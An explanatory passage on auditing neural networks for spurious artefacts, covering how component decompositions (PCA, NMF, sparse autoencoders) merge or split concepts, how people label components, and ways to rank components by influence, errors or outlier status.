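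Having too few components also causes merging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single feature on artificial data containing two concepts whose directions were at right angles. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned the more common one correctly. When the rarer concept occurred only alongside the common one, the learned direction included both, with the rarer concept at about a quarter of the common one's weight. When the two tended not to occur together, the rarer concept's weight was negative. The SAE mixes the concepts in these cases because representing both imperfectly gives a lower squared error than representing one perfectly and ignoring the other.

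This suggests a test for merging. Chanin and colleagues add features to a trained SAE, continue training, and measure how far the old directions move along the new ones compared with random directions. In a language model, merging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, and some remained with 65,536. An analyst with 25 NMF components can run a similar test by refitting with a larger k and matching the old components to the new ones. If an old component has lost something that resembles an added component, it was probably a mixture.

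Adding components does not separate two concepts that always occur together. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) controlled the correlation between concepts in artificial sentences, for instance by making positive sentiment more common in sentences about science. Supervised classifiers and one type of SAE detected the concepts equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, but less well above it. An SAE trained on the differences between pairs of sentences still detected them well at very high correlations. In theory, a couple of examples in which one concept occurs without the other are enough to separate them.

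Labels alone do not reliably separate concepts that occur together either. *ICON decomposition* describes an experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, in which the concept activation vectors for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in nearly the same direction because both occur almost only in pictures of men. Steering a generative model along the necktie direction also added facial hair.

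For PCA and SVD, rotating the components after fitting sometimes helps. Varimax rotation finds axes on which a few values are large and the rest are close to zero. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), it produced more coherent groups of photographs than plain SVD. The paper shows this comparison for only two components, one of them hand-picked, so it is weak evidence for the method in general. Rotation also cannot recover an artefact that lies outside the components the analyst kept.

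### Split components

The opposite problem is a concept spread over several components. In the neutrino model, 194 of the SAE's 1,024 features became less active as the share of auxiliary pulses rose, but only two passed the tests for a feature that detects clean events. In the experiment with artificial sentences, Mueller, Lee and colleagues generally needed about ten SAE features to predict a concept as well as possible, although most features responded to only one concept.

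Splitting can leave gaps in a component that otherwise looks right. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities that does not respond to New York and Detroit because those cities have their own features. This is called feature absorption, and it becomes more common as the dictionary grows. A "ruler" component could similarly miss every ruler with a blue edge.

Similar directions are one sign of splitting, but it is also worth checking whether the components are active in the same rows. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine the two in a measure of effective interference:

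interference = cosine between the directions × average product of the coefficients

Two directions with a cosine of 0.9 have no interference if no image contains both. They may then be two versions of one concept, such as black and transparent rulers. Two directions at right angles also have no interference, but if they are always active together, they may be parts of one object, such as a ruler's tick marks and its edge. Interference alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the analyst should look at both the cosine and whether the directions are active together.

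### Concepts that need a region or several dimensions

Some concepts do not correspond to any single direction. Costa and Tolooshams mention cyclic concepts such as the days of the week, which language models can arrange in a circle. Suppose a network represented the angle of a ruler in the same way, with ruler images spread evenly around a circle of radius 5. The shifts would cancel, so the average shift δ would be zero, and comparing the averages with and without a ruler would reveal nothing. If 20 per cent of images contained a ruler, the rulers would still add a variance of 2.5 in each of two directions. PCA would return two components with equal variance, neither of which could be interpreted alone.

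Mixtures of factor analysers, the method behind the regions in *From Directions to Regions*, allow for such structure. They describe each activation as

activation = centre of a region + local directions × their amounts + noise

Shafran and colleagues fit up to 32,000 regions, with ten local directions in each. In one region of a language model's activation space, the centre corresponds to genres of fiction, and the local directions distinguish fantasy, television comedy and detective stories. The local directions can be rotated together without changing the fit, so the meaningful unit is the ten-dimensional space they span rather than any one direction.

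Tasks differ in whether a concept depends on the region or on local variation. Shafran and colleagues' method isolated Gemma-2's representation of a city's continent just as well when it used only the cluster centres. On a multiple-choice task, where the variable is the position of the correct answer, using only the centres reduced accuracy from 80 to 39 per cent. An analyst who reads only the centres could therefore miss an artefact that causes small, regular changes within every cluster.

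### Signs in the data

Several of these situations leave traces that an analyst can look for before naming the components:

| Sign | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No component shows rulers, but the images with the largest reconstruction errors do | Rulers are too rare or too weak for the current k | Increase k, or use a sample with more rulers |
| Every top-activating example shows a ruler and a lesion, never a ruler alone | The data may not separate them | Use patches, or add images of rulers on plain skin |
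| The top-activating examples form two unrelated groups | Merging | Increase k, or rotate the PCA components |
| Several components show rulers of different kinds | Splitting | Compare their directions and the rows in which they are active, then treat them as a group |
| Traces of one pattern appear in many NMF components and change with the random seed | The pattern is in nearly every image | Add images without it |
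| Two PCA components have similar variance, and their coefficients form a ring when plotted together | The concept needs two dimensions | Interpret the pair together |

An artefact can be present in the network even when none of these signs appear. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found no feature in the neutrino model's final layer for depth in the detector, but an SAE trained on the second layer had one that detected it almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.986. No individual feature in the final layer passed the tests for the shape of an event, but a linear model could partly predict the shape from all of that layer's activations together.

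## Labelling components by hand

To label a component, a person has to work out what the inputs that express it have in common. In an audit, they often only need to decide whether the component represents something that belongs to the task or something that just appears alongside it in the photographs. People can decide this much faster than they can think of a good name, which matters when there are thousands of components.

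### What the labeller sees

For an image network, the labeller usually starts with about five of the images that activate the component most strongly. These are rarely enough on their own to show what the component represents. For example, five photographs of moles with rulers also share skin, a lesion and similar lighting, and the component could represent any of these.

A heat map narrows the choice of labels by showing which region of each photograph expresses the component, but it can't separate objects that overlap. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) gives the example of a photograph whose heat map covers both a cougar and some wires. Singla and Feizi altered the photograph to increase the activation as much as possible, and the resulting image showed that the wires were responsible.

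Labellers seem to use synthetic images much less than heat maps. Singla and Feizi asked crowd workers to explain their decisions in writing. The workers used "highlighted", which referred to the heat maps, more than 1,200 times, and "amplified", which referred to the synthetic images, only 29 times. This is partly because the instructions told them to consult the synthetic images only when the heat maps were unclear.

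### The rule for a decision

The wording of the labelling rule can change the labels workers give. Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing what the object is. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because people can recognise a dog without seeing its limbs. In the final version, workers chose whether the feature was part of the main object, part of a separate object, or background.

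The first wording would cause similar trouble in dermatology. A melanoma may have several warning signs, so a doctor could still diagnose it with one of them hidden, but that does not make the hidden sign spurious. Asking whether the feature is part of the lesion works for rulers, ink and adhesive patches, but not for a colour shift from a scanner, which affects the lesion as much as the skin around it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) points out that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes knowledge of the subject, so for skin lesions at least one labeller should be a dermatologist.

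### Labelling ten thousand components in 13 hours

The largest exercise of this kind, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The aim was to find harmful spurious features, meaning those that can trigger a class on their own. One example is a bird feeder, which several networks classify as "hummingbird" even when there is no bird in the picture.

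They used the layer just before the output, which has 2,048 neurons. From this layer the network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. It multiplies every activation by a weight specific to the class, adds up the products and adds a constant. Neuhaus and colleagues put these products into the matrix instead of the activations themselves:

zⱼ = wⱼ × aⱼ

A neuron whose weight for "hummingbird" is close to zero then barely affects the hummingbird matrix, however much its activation varies. Each class has its own matrix, with one row per training image of that class, and its own PCA.

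Because the logit is a plain sum of the products, it splits exactly into contributions from the components:

logit = average logit for the class + contribution 1 + contribution 2 + …

contribution = (sum of the direction's weights) × (the image's centred score along the direction)

For example, take a layer with two neurons and an image whose products exceed the class average by (3, 1). Suppose the principal directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). The image scores 3 along (0.8, 0.6), whose weights add up to 1.4, so this component contributes 3 × 1.4 = 4.2. It scores 1 along (0.6, −0.8), whose weights add up to −0.2, so this component contributes 1 × −0.2 = −0.2. The total, 4, is how far the image's logit lies above the average.

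This also solves the problem of PCA's arbitrary signs. Reversing a direction changes the sign of both factors, so the contribution stays the same. To find what raises the score for a class, a labeller can therefore look only at the images with the largest contributions, instead of studying both ends of the component. The split is exact only at the last layer before the output, where the network only takes a weighted sum.

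Nobody could inspect 2,048 components for each of 1,000 classes, so Neuhaus and colleagues reduced the number automatically:

1. Keep the 128 components with the most variance.
2. For each of them, start from a plain grey image and change its pixels, within a fixed limit, so as to increase the component's contribution as much as possible.
3. Show each synthetic image to the network and keep the ten that it assigns to the class with the highest confidence.

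If the synthetic image shows a feeder and no bird, but the network classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, then the feeder is probably enough to trigger the class. This test depends on starting from a grey image, because an image that starts as a photograph of a hummingbird will still contain the hummingbird at the end.

The method needs an adversarially robust network, one trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input. With an ordinary network, the same procedure produces meaningless noise. Someone auditing an ordinary skin-lesion classifier would have to work without these synthetic images, or find the components in a robust network and check whether the ordinary classifier has them too.

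The labeller's screen shows the synthetic image, the five training images with the largest contributions, and a heat map for each of the six. Below them are two buttons, "spurious" and "not spurious". The labeller marks a component as spurious only if

- the synthetic image mainly shows an object that does not belong to the class,
- the five training images consistently show that object, and
- the heat maps mostly lie outside the class object.

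Each class took about 45 seconds on average, and all 1,000 took about 13 hours. That is 4.5 seconds per component, far less than the three minutes assumed earlier for naming one. At this speed, a person could review 25 components in two minutes, but would end up with a list of the suspicious ones and no description of the rest.

The labeller, a machine learning researcher, marked 337 components. A second person checked these and rejected 15, which left 322 components in 233 classes. The two agreed on 96 per cent of the components checked, but the second person did not re-examine the 9,663 that the first had left unmarked. If a second look had changed the verdict on 1 per cent of those, the list would have grown by 97.

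The automatic selection can also hide an artefact. A ruler might make a network somewhat more likely to diagnose melanoma without being enough for the diagnosis on its own. The synthetic image for the ruler component would then get a low confidence, and the labeller might never see that component. Ten components per class was a sensible limit for 1,000 classes, but a labeller has time to inspect many more per class when the network has only a few diagnoses.

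### Components compared with single neurons

Singla and Feizi had labelled single neurons in the corresponding layer of another robust network. For each class they chose the five neurons with the largest average contribution to the logit. The two projects differ in several ways:

| | Singla and Feizi | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Single neuron | Principal component |
| Number judged | 1,160, in 232 classes | 10,000, in 1,000 classes |
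| Labellers | Five crowd workers each, by majority vote | One researcher, with a check of the components marked |
| Main evidence | Heat map | Synthetic image, photographs and heat map together |
| Marked as spurious | 160 (14%), in 93 classes | 322 (3%), in 233 classes |

The crowd workers were slower, partly because they also had to rate their confidence and give reasons. They earned ten cents per judgement and about $8 an hour, which implies roughly 45 seconds per judgement. Five workers judged each neuron, so the whole set took more than 70 hours of labour.

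The percentage is lower for components mainly because Neuhaus and colleagues applied a stricter rule, accepting only features that could trigger the class alone. Their search also found spurious features in classes where the labelling of single neurons had reported none. This was true of 46 classes, including hummingbird, of the 100 in Spurious ImageNet, the test set they built from their results.

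How the neurons were ranked helps explain this. Suppose a feeder adds 10 to the logit but appears in only 15 per cent of hummingbird images, while the bird's beak adds 3 in every image. The feeder's average contribution is 1.5 and the beak's is 3, so a ranking by average puts the beak first. But the feeder's variance is 0.15 × 0.85 × 10² = 12.75 and the beak's is 0, so PCA picks out the feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues found that the top five neurons for a class often showed similar images, whereas the principal components showed different groups within the class.

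Ranking by average can find a spurious feature that is present in nearly every image of a class, which PCA tends to miss. For the classes "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", the workers judged all five neurons to be spurious.

### How well people understand components

Quick decisions are useful only if people understand the components they are shown. Zhang and colleagues tested this understanding with 157 participants, each of whom saw components from only one of three methods. In every trial, participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted and five candidate components from the same class, each illustrated by five example images. They had to choose the component that matched the region, with a 20 per cent chance of guessing correctly. They also described each candidate in one or two words.

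| Network and photographs | NMF | k-means | PCA | Confidence with NMF | Confidence with PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74% | 66% | 38% | 78% | 78% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 63% | 45% | 40% | 69% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 81% | 79% | 57% | 80% | 61% |

NMF was clearly better than PCA in all three settings, although PCA reproduced the networks' predictions most accurately. NMF's advantage over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. Zhang and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20 per cent, which probably favoured PCA, since people who cannot make sense of the components are the most likely to score that low.

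On ImageNet with ResNet-50, people who used PCA components were wrong more often than right, yet felt as sure as those who used NMF. Their confidence was close to their accuracy only with the bird photographs. A labeller's confidence is therefore weak evidence that they have understood a component, which is a problem for anyone who labels alone.

A good score in the matching task does not prove that someone could name the component, because people can match images by colour or texture without knowing what they show. Agreement between labellers should be a better guide, although it separated the methods less clearly than accuracy did. Zhang and colleagues converted the short descriptions into word vectors and calculated the average cosine similarity between participants. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, it was 0.59 for NMF and 0.52 for PCA, a difference that could be due to chance. For the birds,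 it was 0.70 for NMF and 0.59 for PCA, a significant difference.

For CRAFT, Fel and colleagues tested whether a component's examples look as though they belong together. Participants saw five image crops, four from one component and one from a different component of the same class, and had to pick the odd one out. Machine learning experts were right 70 per cent of the time and laypeople 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. When the crops came from sub-concepts, found by factorising an earlier layer, the figures rose to 75 and 67 per cent, but the improvement was significant only for laypeople.

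A harder test is whether components help people to predict what a network will do. Fel and colleagues showed participants images together with the network's decisions and an explanation, and then asked them to predict its decisions on new images. The averages over three sessions were:

| Task | No explanation | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased network | 62% | 71% | 94% |
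| Types of leaf | 75% | 79% | 86% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 47% | 52% |

The first task is the closest to an audit because its purpose is to reveal a bias, and CRAFT helped a great deal there. On the fox task, participants with CRAFT's explanations did worse than those with none, and none of the other methods Fel and colleagues compared improved on having no explanation either. Component explanations may work best when a network follows a simple, visible rule, which would make them more useful for finding rulers than for finding subtler artefacts.

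### Naming the components of a language model

With language models, people often name a component by reading a list of the items at its two ends. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this for the characters that a model can play. They had three language models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as "gamer" or "oracle", and averaged the activations for each role. This gave a matrix of 377 to 463 rows, because some roles produced separate rows for full and partial role-play. They then applied PCA. The ends of the leading components in Llama 3.3 70B were:

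| Component | Roles at one end | Roles at the other end | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard | interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant | Role-playing to Assistant-like |
| 2 | avatar, egregore, swarm, hive, synthesizer | teenager, amateur, fool, comedian, procrastinator | Collective to individual |
| 3 | idealist, survivor, blogger, evangelist, altruist | robot, mathematician, virus, examiner, void | Passionate to robotic? |

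The question mark is in the original. The third components of the other two models have different names, "empathetic to blunt" and "solitary to relational", also with question marks. For component 2, "impersonal to fallible" would fit the list about as well as "collective to individual".

There is much more evidence for the name of the first component. The roles' positions along it are nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Lu and colleagues found that each model's normal activations lay almost at the Assistant-like end of this component and nearer the middle of the others. They also subtracted a model's average activations in a role from its normal activations, and the resulting direction had a cosine of more than 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer. Steering the models away from the Assistant along this direction made them take on other identities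 more readily, which is evidence about their behaviour that a list of roles cannot provide.

All the names depend on the roles in the matrix, because PCA can only find differences between the roles supplied. The team drew up the list of roles with the help of another language model. Repeating the work with 240 character traits gave a similar first component, which makes it less likely that the result is an accident of the list. But Lu and colleagues warn that the first component of another model may not have the same meaning, and they recommend calculating the difference directly.

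*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that two components explain 59 per cent of the variance between 385 personality traits in a model's activations. The paper interprets one component as intellectual refinement and competence, and the other as warmth, based on the traits with the largest weights. A 1968 study gives these names some outside support, since it found an intellectual and a social dimension in people's judgements of the same kind of words. But knowing that result in advance also makes it easier to see those dimensions in a list of traits.

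Other names have less support. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) names its second component "identity adherence", with Chinese culture at one end and Indian culture at the other. A reader given only the two ends would be more likely to suggest "region". With so few examples at each end, many names fit, and the choice depends largely on who makes it.

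### Components without a clear meaning

Sometimes no name fits a component. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, applied NMF to the network of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Each of the network's 20 blocks has an activation vector for every square of the board, so 10,000 positions gave a matrix of 640,000 rows for each block. They factorised each matrix into 36 components, which can be shown as heat maps on a chessboard.

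Some of the 720 components were easy to interpret. One marked squares that a player's pieces could reach diagonally, and another seemed to count how many enemy pieces could move to each square. Most of those in the later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that they may have used the wrong number of components, that activations deep in the network may no longer correspond to the squares at their position, or that the components may represent something too complex to understand without looking at earlier layers.

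A component that the labeller cannot explain can still matter to the network, so a labelling form needs an option for it. If the only options are "spurious" and "not spurious", such a component ends up labelled "not spurious" and treated as harmless. In an audit, it is better to put unexplained components in a separate category and return to those that affect the diagnosis.

McGrath and colleagues displayed their components on 50 randomly chosen positions instead of the most strongly activating ones. Random positions make it easier to notice where an interpretation fails. They report that their interpretations held in most of these positions, but they don't consider any interpretation definitive until someone has tested it quantitatively, ideally by changing the input.

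### Labels that fail on other images

Five examples are a small sample. Even if 80 per cent of the images that express a component show a ruler, five chosen at random will all show one about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The top-activating examples are also not a random sample, and the component may respond to something else at lower strengths.

To check for this, Singla and Feizi took the 65 images of a class that activated a neuron most strongly, and showed workers the top five beside the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 spurious neurons, most workers agreed that both groups showed the same feature. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes and repeated the check. The labels passed for 96 per cent of the neurons that represented part of the object, but for only 87 per cent of the 630 spurious ones, whose labels matter most to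 an auditor.

Those checks used more images from the same collection, but a label can also fail when the collection changes. Neuhaus and colleagues sorted nine million pictures from another collection, OpenImages, by how strongly they expressed the bird-feeder component for "hummingbird". Many of the top pictures showed red flowers. Hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, so the component responds to both, and OpenImages contains few such feeders, so flowers took many of the top places. The label "bird feeder" described the ImageNet pictures accurately but did not cover everything the direction responds to. Similarly, a component that looks like "ruler" in one hospital's photographs might respond to printed scales or rows of text in another's.

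### When nobody expects the artefact

All of this assumes that the labeller would recognise an artefact on seeing it. Adebayo and colleagues tested this assumption for three other kinds of explanation, using networks that they had deliberately trained to rely on an artefact. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned half of the participants about possible artefacts and told the others nothing. The median ratings for the defective classifier were:

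| What participants saw | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps of important pixels | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for concept activation vectors | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the defective classifier. When people were warned, only those who saw concept scores rejected it. But the warning also lowered this group's rating of a sound classifier, from 4 to 3. The difference between their ratings of the two classifiers was one point with or without the warning, so the warning may have made people more suspicious in general without making them better at telling the two apart.

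*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective even for unknown artefacts. It also proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task.

Factorisation, unlike concept scores, does not require somebody to choose the right concept to test. Adebayo and colleagues did not test factorisation, but they did examine ACE. Its segmentation step isolated a hospital tag in only 25 per cent of the images they tried, and it was ineffective for a striped pattern and a blurred background. A factorisation with one row per position does not depend on segmentation, so it might do better. The labeller would still have to notice the artefact, and someone who is not expecting blurred backgrounds could look at five photographs of dogs against blurred backgrounds and write "dog".

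## Reducing the inspection by ranking components and using a few labelled examples

A skin-lesion classifier with eight diagnoses and 25 components per diagnosis has 200 components, which would take ten hours to name at three minutes each. An analyst who only wants to find artefacts can save most of that time by ranking the components and starting at the top. Neuhaus and colleagues did something similar when they cut 128 components per class to ten. The analyst can rank components by how much they influence the prediction, how closely they are tied to the network's mistakes, or how unusual they are. Once any component has revealed a few pictures of an artefact, the analyst can use those pictures to search for the rest directly.

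### Ranking by influence

The best-known measure of influence is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced together with CAVs. Suppose the layers after the chosen one turn the activations a into a class score F(a). For a direction v,

sensitivity = ∇F(a) · v

The gradient ∇F(a) lists how fast the class score rises with each neuron's activation, so the sensitivity is how fast the class score rises as the activations move along v. The TCAV score is the share of images with positive sensitivity. A TCAV score near 1 means the concept almost always raises the class score, one near 0 means it almost always lowers it, and one near 0.5 suggests it has little influence. To rank components, the analyst uses each column of the dictionary as v.

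Because TCAV counts only the sign of a component's effect, a component that raises the class score very slightly in every image gets the maximum TCAV score of 1. If only one linear layer lies between the activations and the output, the gradient of the class score is the same for every image. Every component with any effect then gets a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1, so the scores can't rank components by the size of their effect.

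Fel and colleagues object that gradients in neural networks are noisy, and get noisier the further the layer is from the output. Gradients also describe only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose the first unit of the ruler concept raises the melanoma score by 10 and further units add nothing. In a photograph with two units, the sensitivity is 0, although removing the ruler would lower the score by 10.

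For CRAFT they therefore vary the coefficients over their whole range. They draw a random number between 0 and 1, called a mask, for each component, multiply the coefficients by the masks, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the network:

Y = F((u ⊙ m)Vᵀ)

Here u is the image's row of coefficients and m the row of masks. Repeating this with many random masks makes the class score Y vary, and the total Sobol index measures how much of that variation involves component i:

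Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the average variance that remains when every other mask is fixed and only mᵢ changes. To estimate the index, one computes the score Y for a set of masks, redraws only mᵢ, and computes the score again as Y′. The estimate is the average of (Y − Y′)² divided by twice the variance of Y.

The earlier image has one unit of lesion texture and one of ruler. If its score is the texture coefficient plus three times the ruler coefficient, then Y = m₁ + 3m₂. A uniform random number between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so texture contributes 1/12 to the variance of Y and the ruler contributes 9/12, which gives total indices of 0.1 and 0.9. If the network instead multiplied the two coefficients, so that a ruler counted only beside a lesion, both indices would be 4/7, or 0.57. They add up to more than 1 because each total index includes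 the interaction.

Fel and colleagues compared the two rankings on 100,000 ImageNet photographs. Removing components in Sobol order lowered the class score faster than removing them in TCAV order, and this also held for components from PCA and independent component analysis. The test somewhat favours Sobol indices because both work by shrinking coefficients.

Sobol indices have no sign, so a band-aid that lowers the melanoma score ranks as high as a ruler that raises it by the same amount, which is convenient in an audit. Rare components are more of a problem. A photograph without a ruler has a ruler coefficient of 0, so masking that coefficient changes nothing. If only 2 per cent of the photographs in a class show a ruler, the ruler component's average index over the class cannot exceed 0.02, however much the ruler affects the score in those photographs. Averaging only over the images that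 express a component avoids this.

### Splitting mixed directions and ranking them by class

Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, combine a ranking by influence with a way of separating merged concepts. They apply SVD to the pooled activations of images from all the ImageNet classes together. For each image and singular vector, they multiply the sensitivity of the class score by the image's coefficient, because a steep gradient matters little if the image barely expresses the direction. They then compare the average for one class with the values for all the others:

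importance = (average for the class − average for other classes) / standard deviation for other classes

This favours directions that matter specifically to one class, which can hide an artefact that affects several classes. In a skin-lesion classifier, Pahde and colleagues found that the network used exactly the same ruler neurons for melanoma and benign keratosis. A ruler component that was important to most diagnoses would get a low score for each of them.

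The top direction for "police van" responded to tyres and police graphics, but also to the chests of dogs. To split such a direction, Graziani and colleagues take the images with the largest coefficients and cluster their activations. The average of each cluster becomes a new direction. This gave one vector for the police logo and another for dog fur, which were no longer at right angles. Another singular vector split into separate directions for babies, teddy bears and necklaces. Most singular vectors in the layer needed no splitting, whereas most single neurons did.

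The clustering method discards clusters with too few images, for instance fewer than five. This rule needs changing for rare artefacts, because a random sample of 500 photographs from ISIC 2019 can be expected to contain about five rulers.

The directions matter for the network's accuracy. When Graziani and colleagues switched off the parts of the layer most involved in the top five directions for each class, accuracy on new images fell from 76.2 to 67.6 per cent. Switching off random parts reduced it to 73.4 per cent.

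None of this identifies artefacts, however. A good classifier depends most on valid evidence, so the most influential components are often the legitimate ones. For "chain saw", CRAFT's components seem to show the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk, and their influence does not distinguish the engine and blade from the rest. When Graziani and colleagues looked for what separates soccer balls from rugby balls, the ball's pattern and shape came first, and players' jerseys and socks appeared mainly in the third direction. An analyst can still use influence to decide which components to inspect last. A component with no effect on any image's score may be an artefact in the data, but the network is not using it.

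### Ranking by the network's mistakes

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (May 2026) instead ranks components by how suspicious they are, based on the idea that a network that relies on an artefact makes two typical mistakes. If it relies on rulers, it misses melanomas photographed without one and raises false alarms over harmless moles photographed with one. Correcting the first mistake inside the network would mean adding "ruler" to the activations, and correcting the second would mean removing it.

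The method needs a trained network and a set of images with correct class labels, but no labels for artefacts. For each class it works as follows:

1. Factorise crops of the images that the network assigns to the class, as in CRAFT.
2. Collect the class's false negatives (images of the class that the network assigned elsewhere) and its false positives (images from elsewhere that the network assigned to the class).
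3. For each of these images, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, and move the activations one step in the direction that lowers the loss. The network's weights stay the same.
4. Set any negative activations to zero, and encode the activations from before and after the step in the NMF dictionary. A component is active if its coefficient is above zero.
5. Average two numbers for each component: how often the step adds it to false negatives, and how often it removes it from false positives. (If the step does the opposite in some images, subtract those.)

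The result is a score between −1 and 1. Suppose the network misses 20 melanomas and raises 10 false alarms. The step adds the ruler component to 14 of the missed melanomas and removes it from 6 of the false alarms, so the component's score is (14/20 + 6/10)/2 = 0.65. A component for irregular borders is already active in 16 of the missed melanomas, so the step can add it to at most four, and the first number in its average cannot exceed 4/20 = 0.2.

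The step is 20,000 times the gradient, because the scores became more reliable as the step grew, until their reliability levelled off. With two classes and only a linear layer left, the gradient points the same way for every false negative of a class, and a step of that size is probably much larger than the original activations. A component then scores highly if it pushes the network towards predicting the class and tends to be missing from the false negatives and present in the false positives.

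Valid evidence can fit that description too. Some melanomas have almost no pigment. If a network missed mainly those and wrongly flagged dark, harmless moles, "dark pigment" would look as suspicious as a ruler. Conversely, an artefact that is active in nearly every image would tend to score low, because there are few images to which it could be added.

The experiments use three image datasets in which a misleading feature matches the class label in 95 per cent of the training images. Waterbirds shows water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land. In CelebA the task is to recognise blond hair, and the misleading feature is gender. Coloured MNIST contains handwritten digits, with each digit usually shown in its own colour.

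On Waterbirds, components with scores above 0.55 mostly showed background, so the paper uses 0.55 as its threshold. This threshold comes from data where the answer was known, so it may not suit a new network. With ten components per class, the method flagged an average of 4.3 components out of at most 20, which usefully reduces what a person has to inspect.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
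| Components flagged | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Correlation with the known feature, flagged components | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Correlation with the known feature, other components | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Worst-group accuracy before suppression | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Worst-group accuracy after suppression | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy after suppressing random components | 43.7% | 45.4% |

The correlations are between whether a component is active and whether the image has the feature. They are averaged over only the statistically significant pairs, ignoring the sign. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy for the combination of class and feature that the network handles worst, such as water birds on land. To suppress the flagged components, the experimenters subtracted them from the activations and rescaled the result to the activations' original length.

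The gains of 17.9 and 10.4 percentage points required no retraining. Methods that retrain the network using bias labels reach 87 to 93 per cent on Waterbirds and 81 to 89 per cent on CelebA, although the Waterbirds figures come from a larger network. The CelebA gain is less certain than it looks, because the result for random components had a standard error of 17.9 points.

On CelebA the flagged components correlate only weakly with gender, none above 0.4. Crops of a single size seem to capture only parts of the concept, such as lips, eye make-up and hair length. One component flagged for the class "blond" shows long blond hair. It may represent hair length, as the paper suggests, or hair colour, which the network is supposed to recognise. The score cannot distinguish between the two, so someone still has to inspect the component.

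On Coloured MNIST, the ranking produced both false alarms and misses. In networks trained on digits with random colours, which had no colour bias, the method still flagged one or two components on average, and suppressing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88 to 82 per cent or less. No component in those networks scored above 0.7, so a higher threshold would have avoided the false alarms. In the biased networks, the method never flagged a component for the digit nine, whose colour was grey. The paper suggests that the network treats grey as the default and does not encode it strongly. Suppression did not help the biased networks, perhaps because the colour components also contained information about the digits' shapes.

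The method needs images that the model misclassifies. If the audit images come from the same clinics as the training images, they include few melanomas without rulers and few harmless moles with them. With only ten false positives, a single image changes the false-positive half of the score by 0.1. Images from another hospital should give more informative errors, provided some of them contain rulers.

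### Looking for outliers

Unusual images or neurons may also be worth inspecting first. Pahde and colleagues review several methods for finding them, mostly by comparing relevance scores, which estimate each neuron's contribution.

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups images for which the network reached its prediction in a similar way. The images in a small group far from the others may share an artefact. Neurons can also be grouped, by treating two neurons as similar if they tend to be relevant in the same images. A cluster of neurons far from the rest may represent something unrelated to the task. DORA also compares neurons, but it describes each one by how strongly the other neurons respond to the images that it responds to most. In a network for skin lesions, Pahde and colleagues found outlying neurons for rulers, band-aids, white hairs, reflections and a bluish tint.

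The analyst can compare components in the same way by using directions instead of neurons. But a concept can form a cluster only if several neurons or components represent it, so the approach suits a sparse autoencoder with thousands of features better than 25 NMF components, which the analyst can simply look at.

A very common artefact may not be an outlier. Pahde and colleagues added static noise to half of the heart recordings with a particular diagnosis. The affected recordings formed a clear group, but they did not stand out as unusual because they made up half of the class. Prototypical Concept-based eXplanations (PCX) found them more easily. PCX fits a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions to the relevance scores of a class, and treats the centre of each as a typical way of reaching the diagnosis. One centre represented predictions that relied on the noise, and it covered exactly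 half of the test recordings.

No method was best for every artefact:

| Artefact | Grouping images (SpRAy) | Grouping neurons | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static noise in heart recordings | A group, but not an outlier | Outlier | Found |
| Insertion tube in bowel images | A group, but not an outlier | A group, but not a clear outlier | Found |
| Pacemaker in chest X-rays | Outlier | Outlier | Not clearly found |
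| Increased brightness in chest X-rays | Outlier | Not found | Found |

Outlier search therefore complements PCA. An artefact adds the most variance when half of the images contain it, which is also when it looks least like an outlier. A rare artefact adds little variance, but its images may still form a small, separate group.

Unusual behaviour can also be medically valid. One of PCX's centres for common moles relied on red skin, and a dermatologist would have to decide whether that is a legitimate clue.

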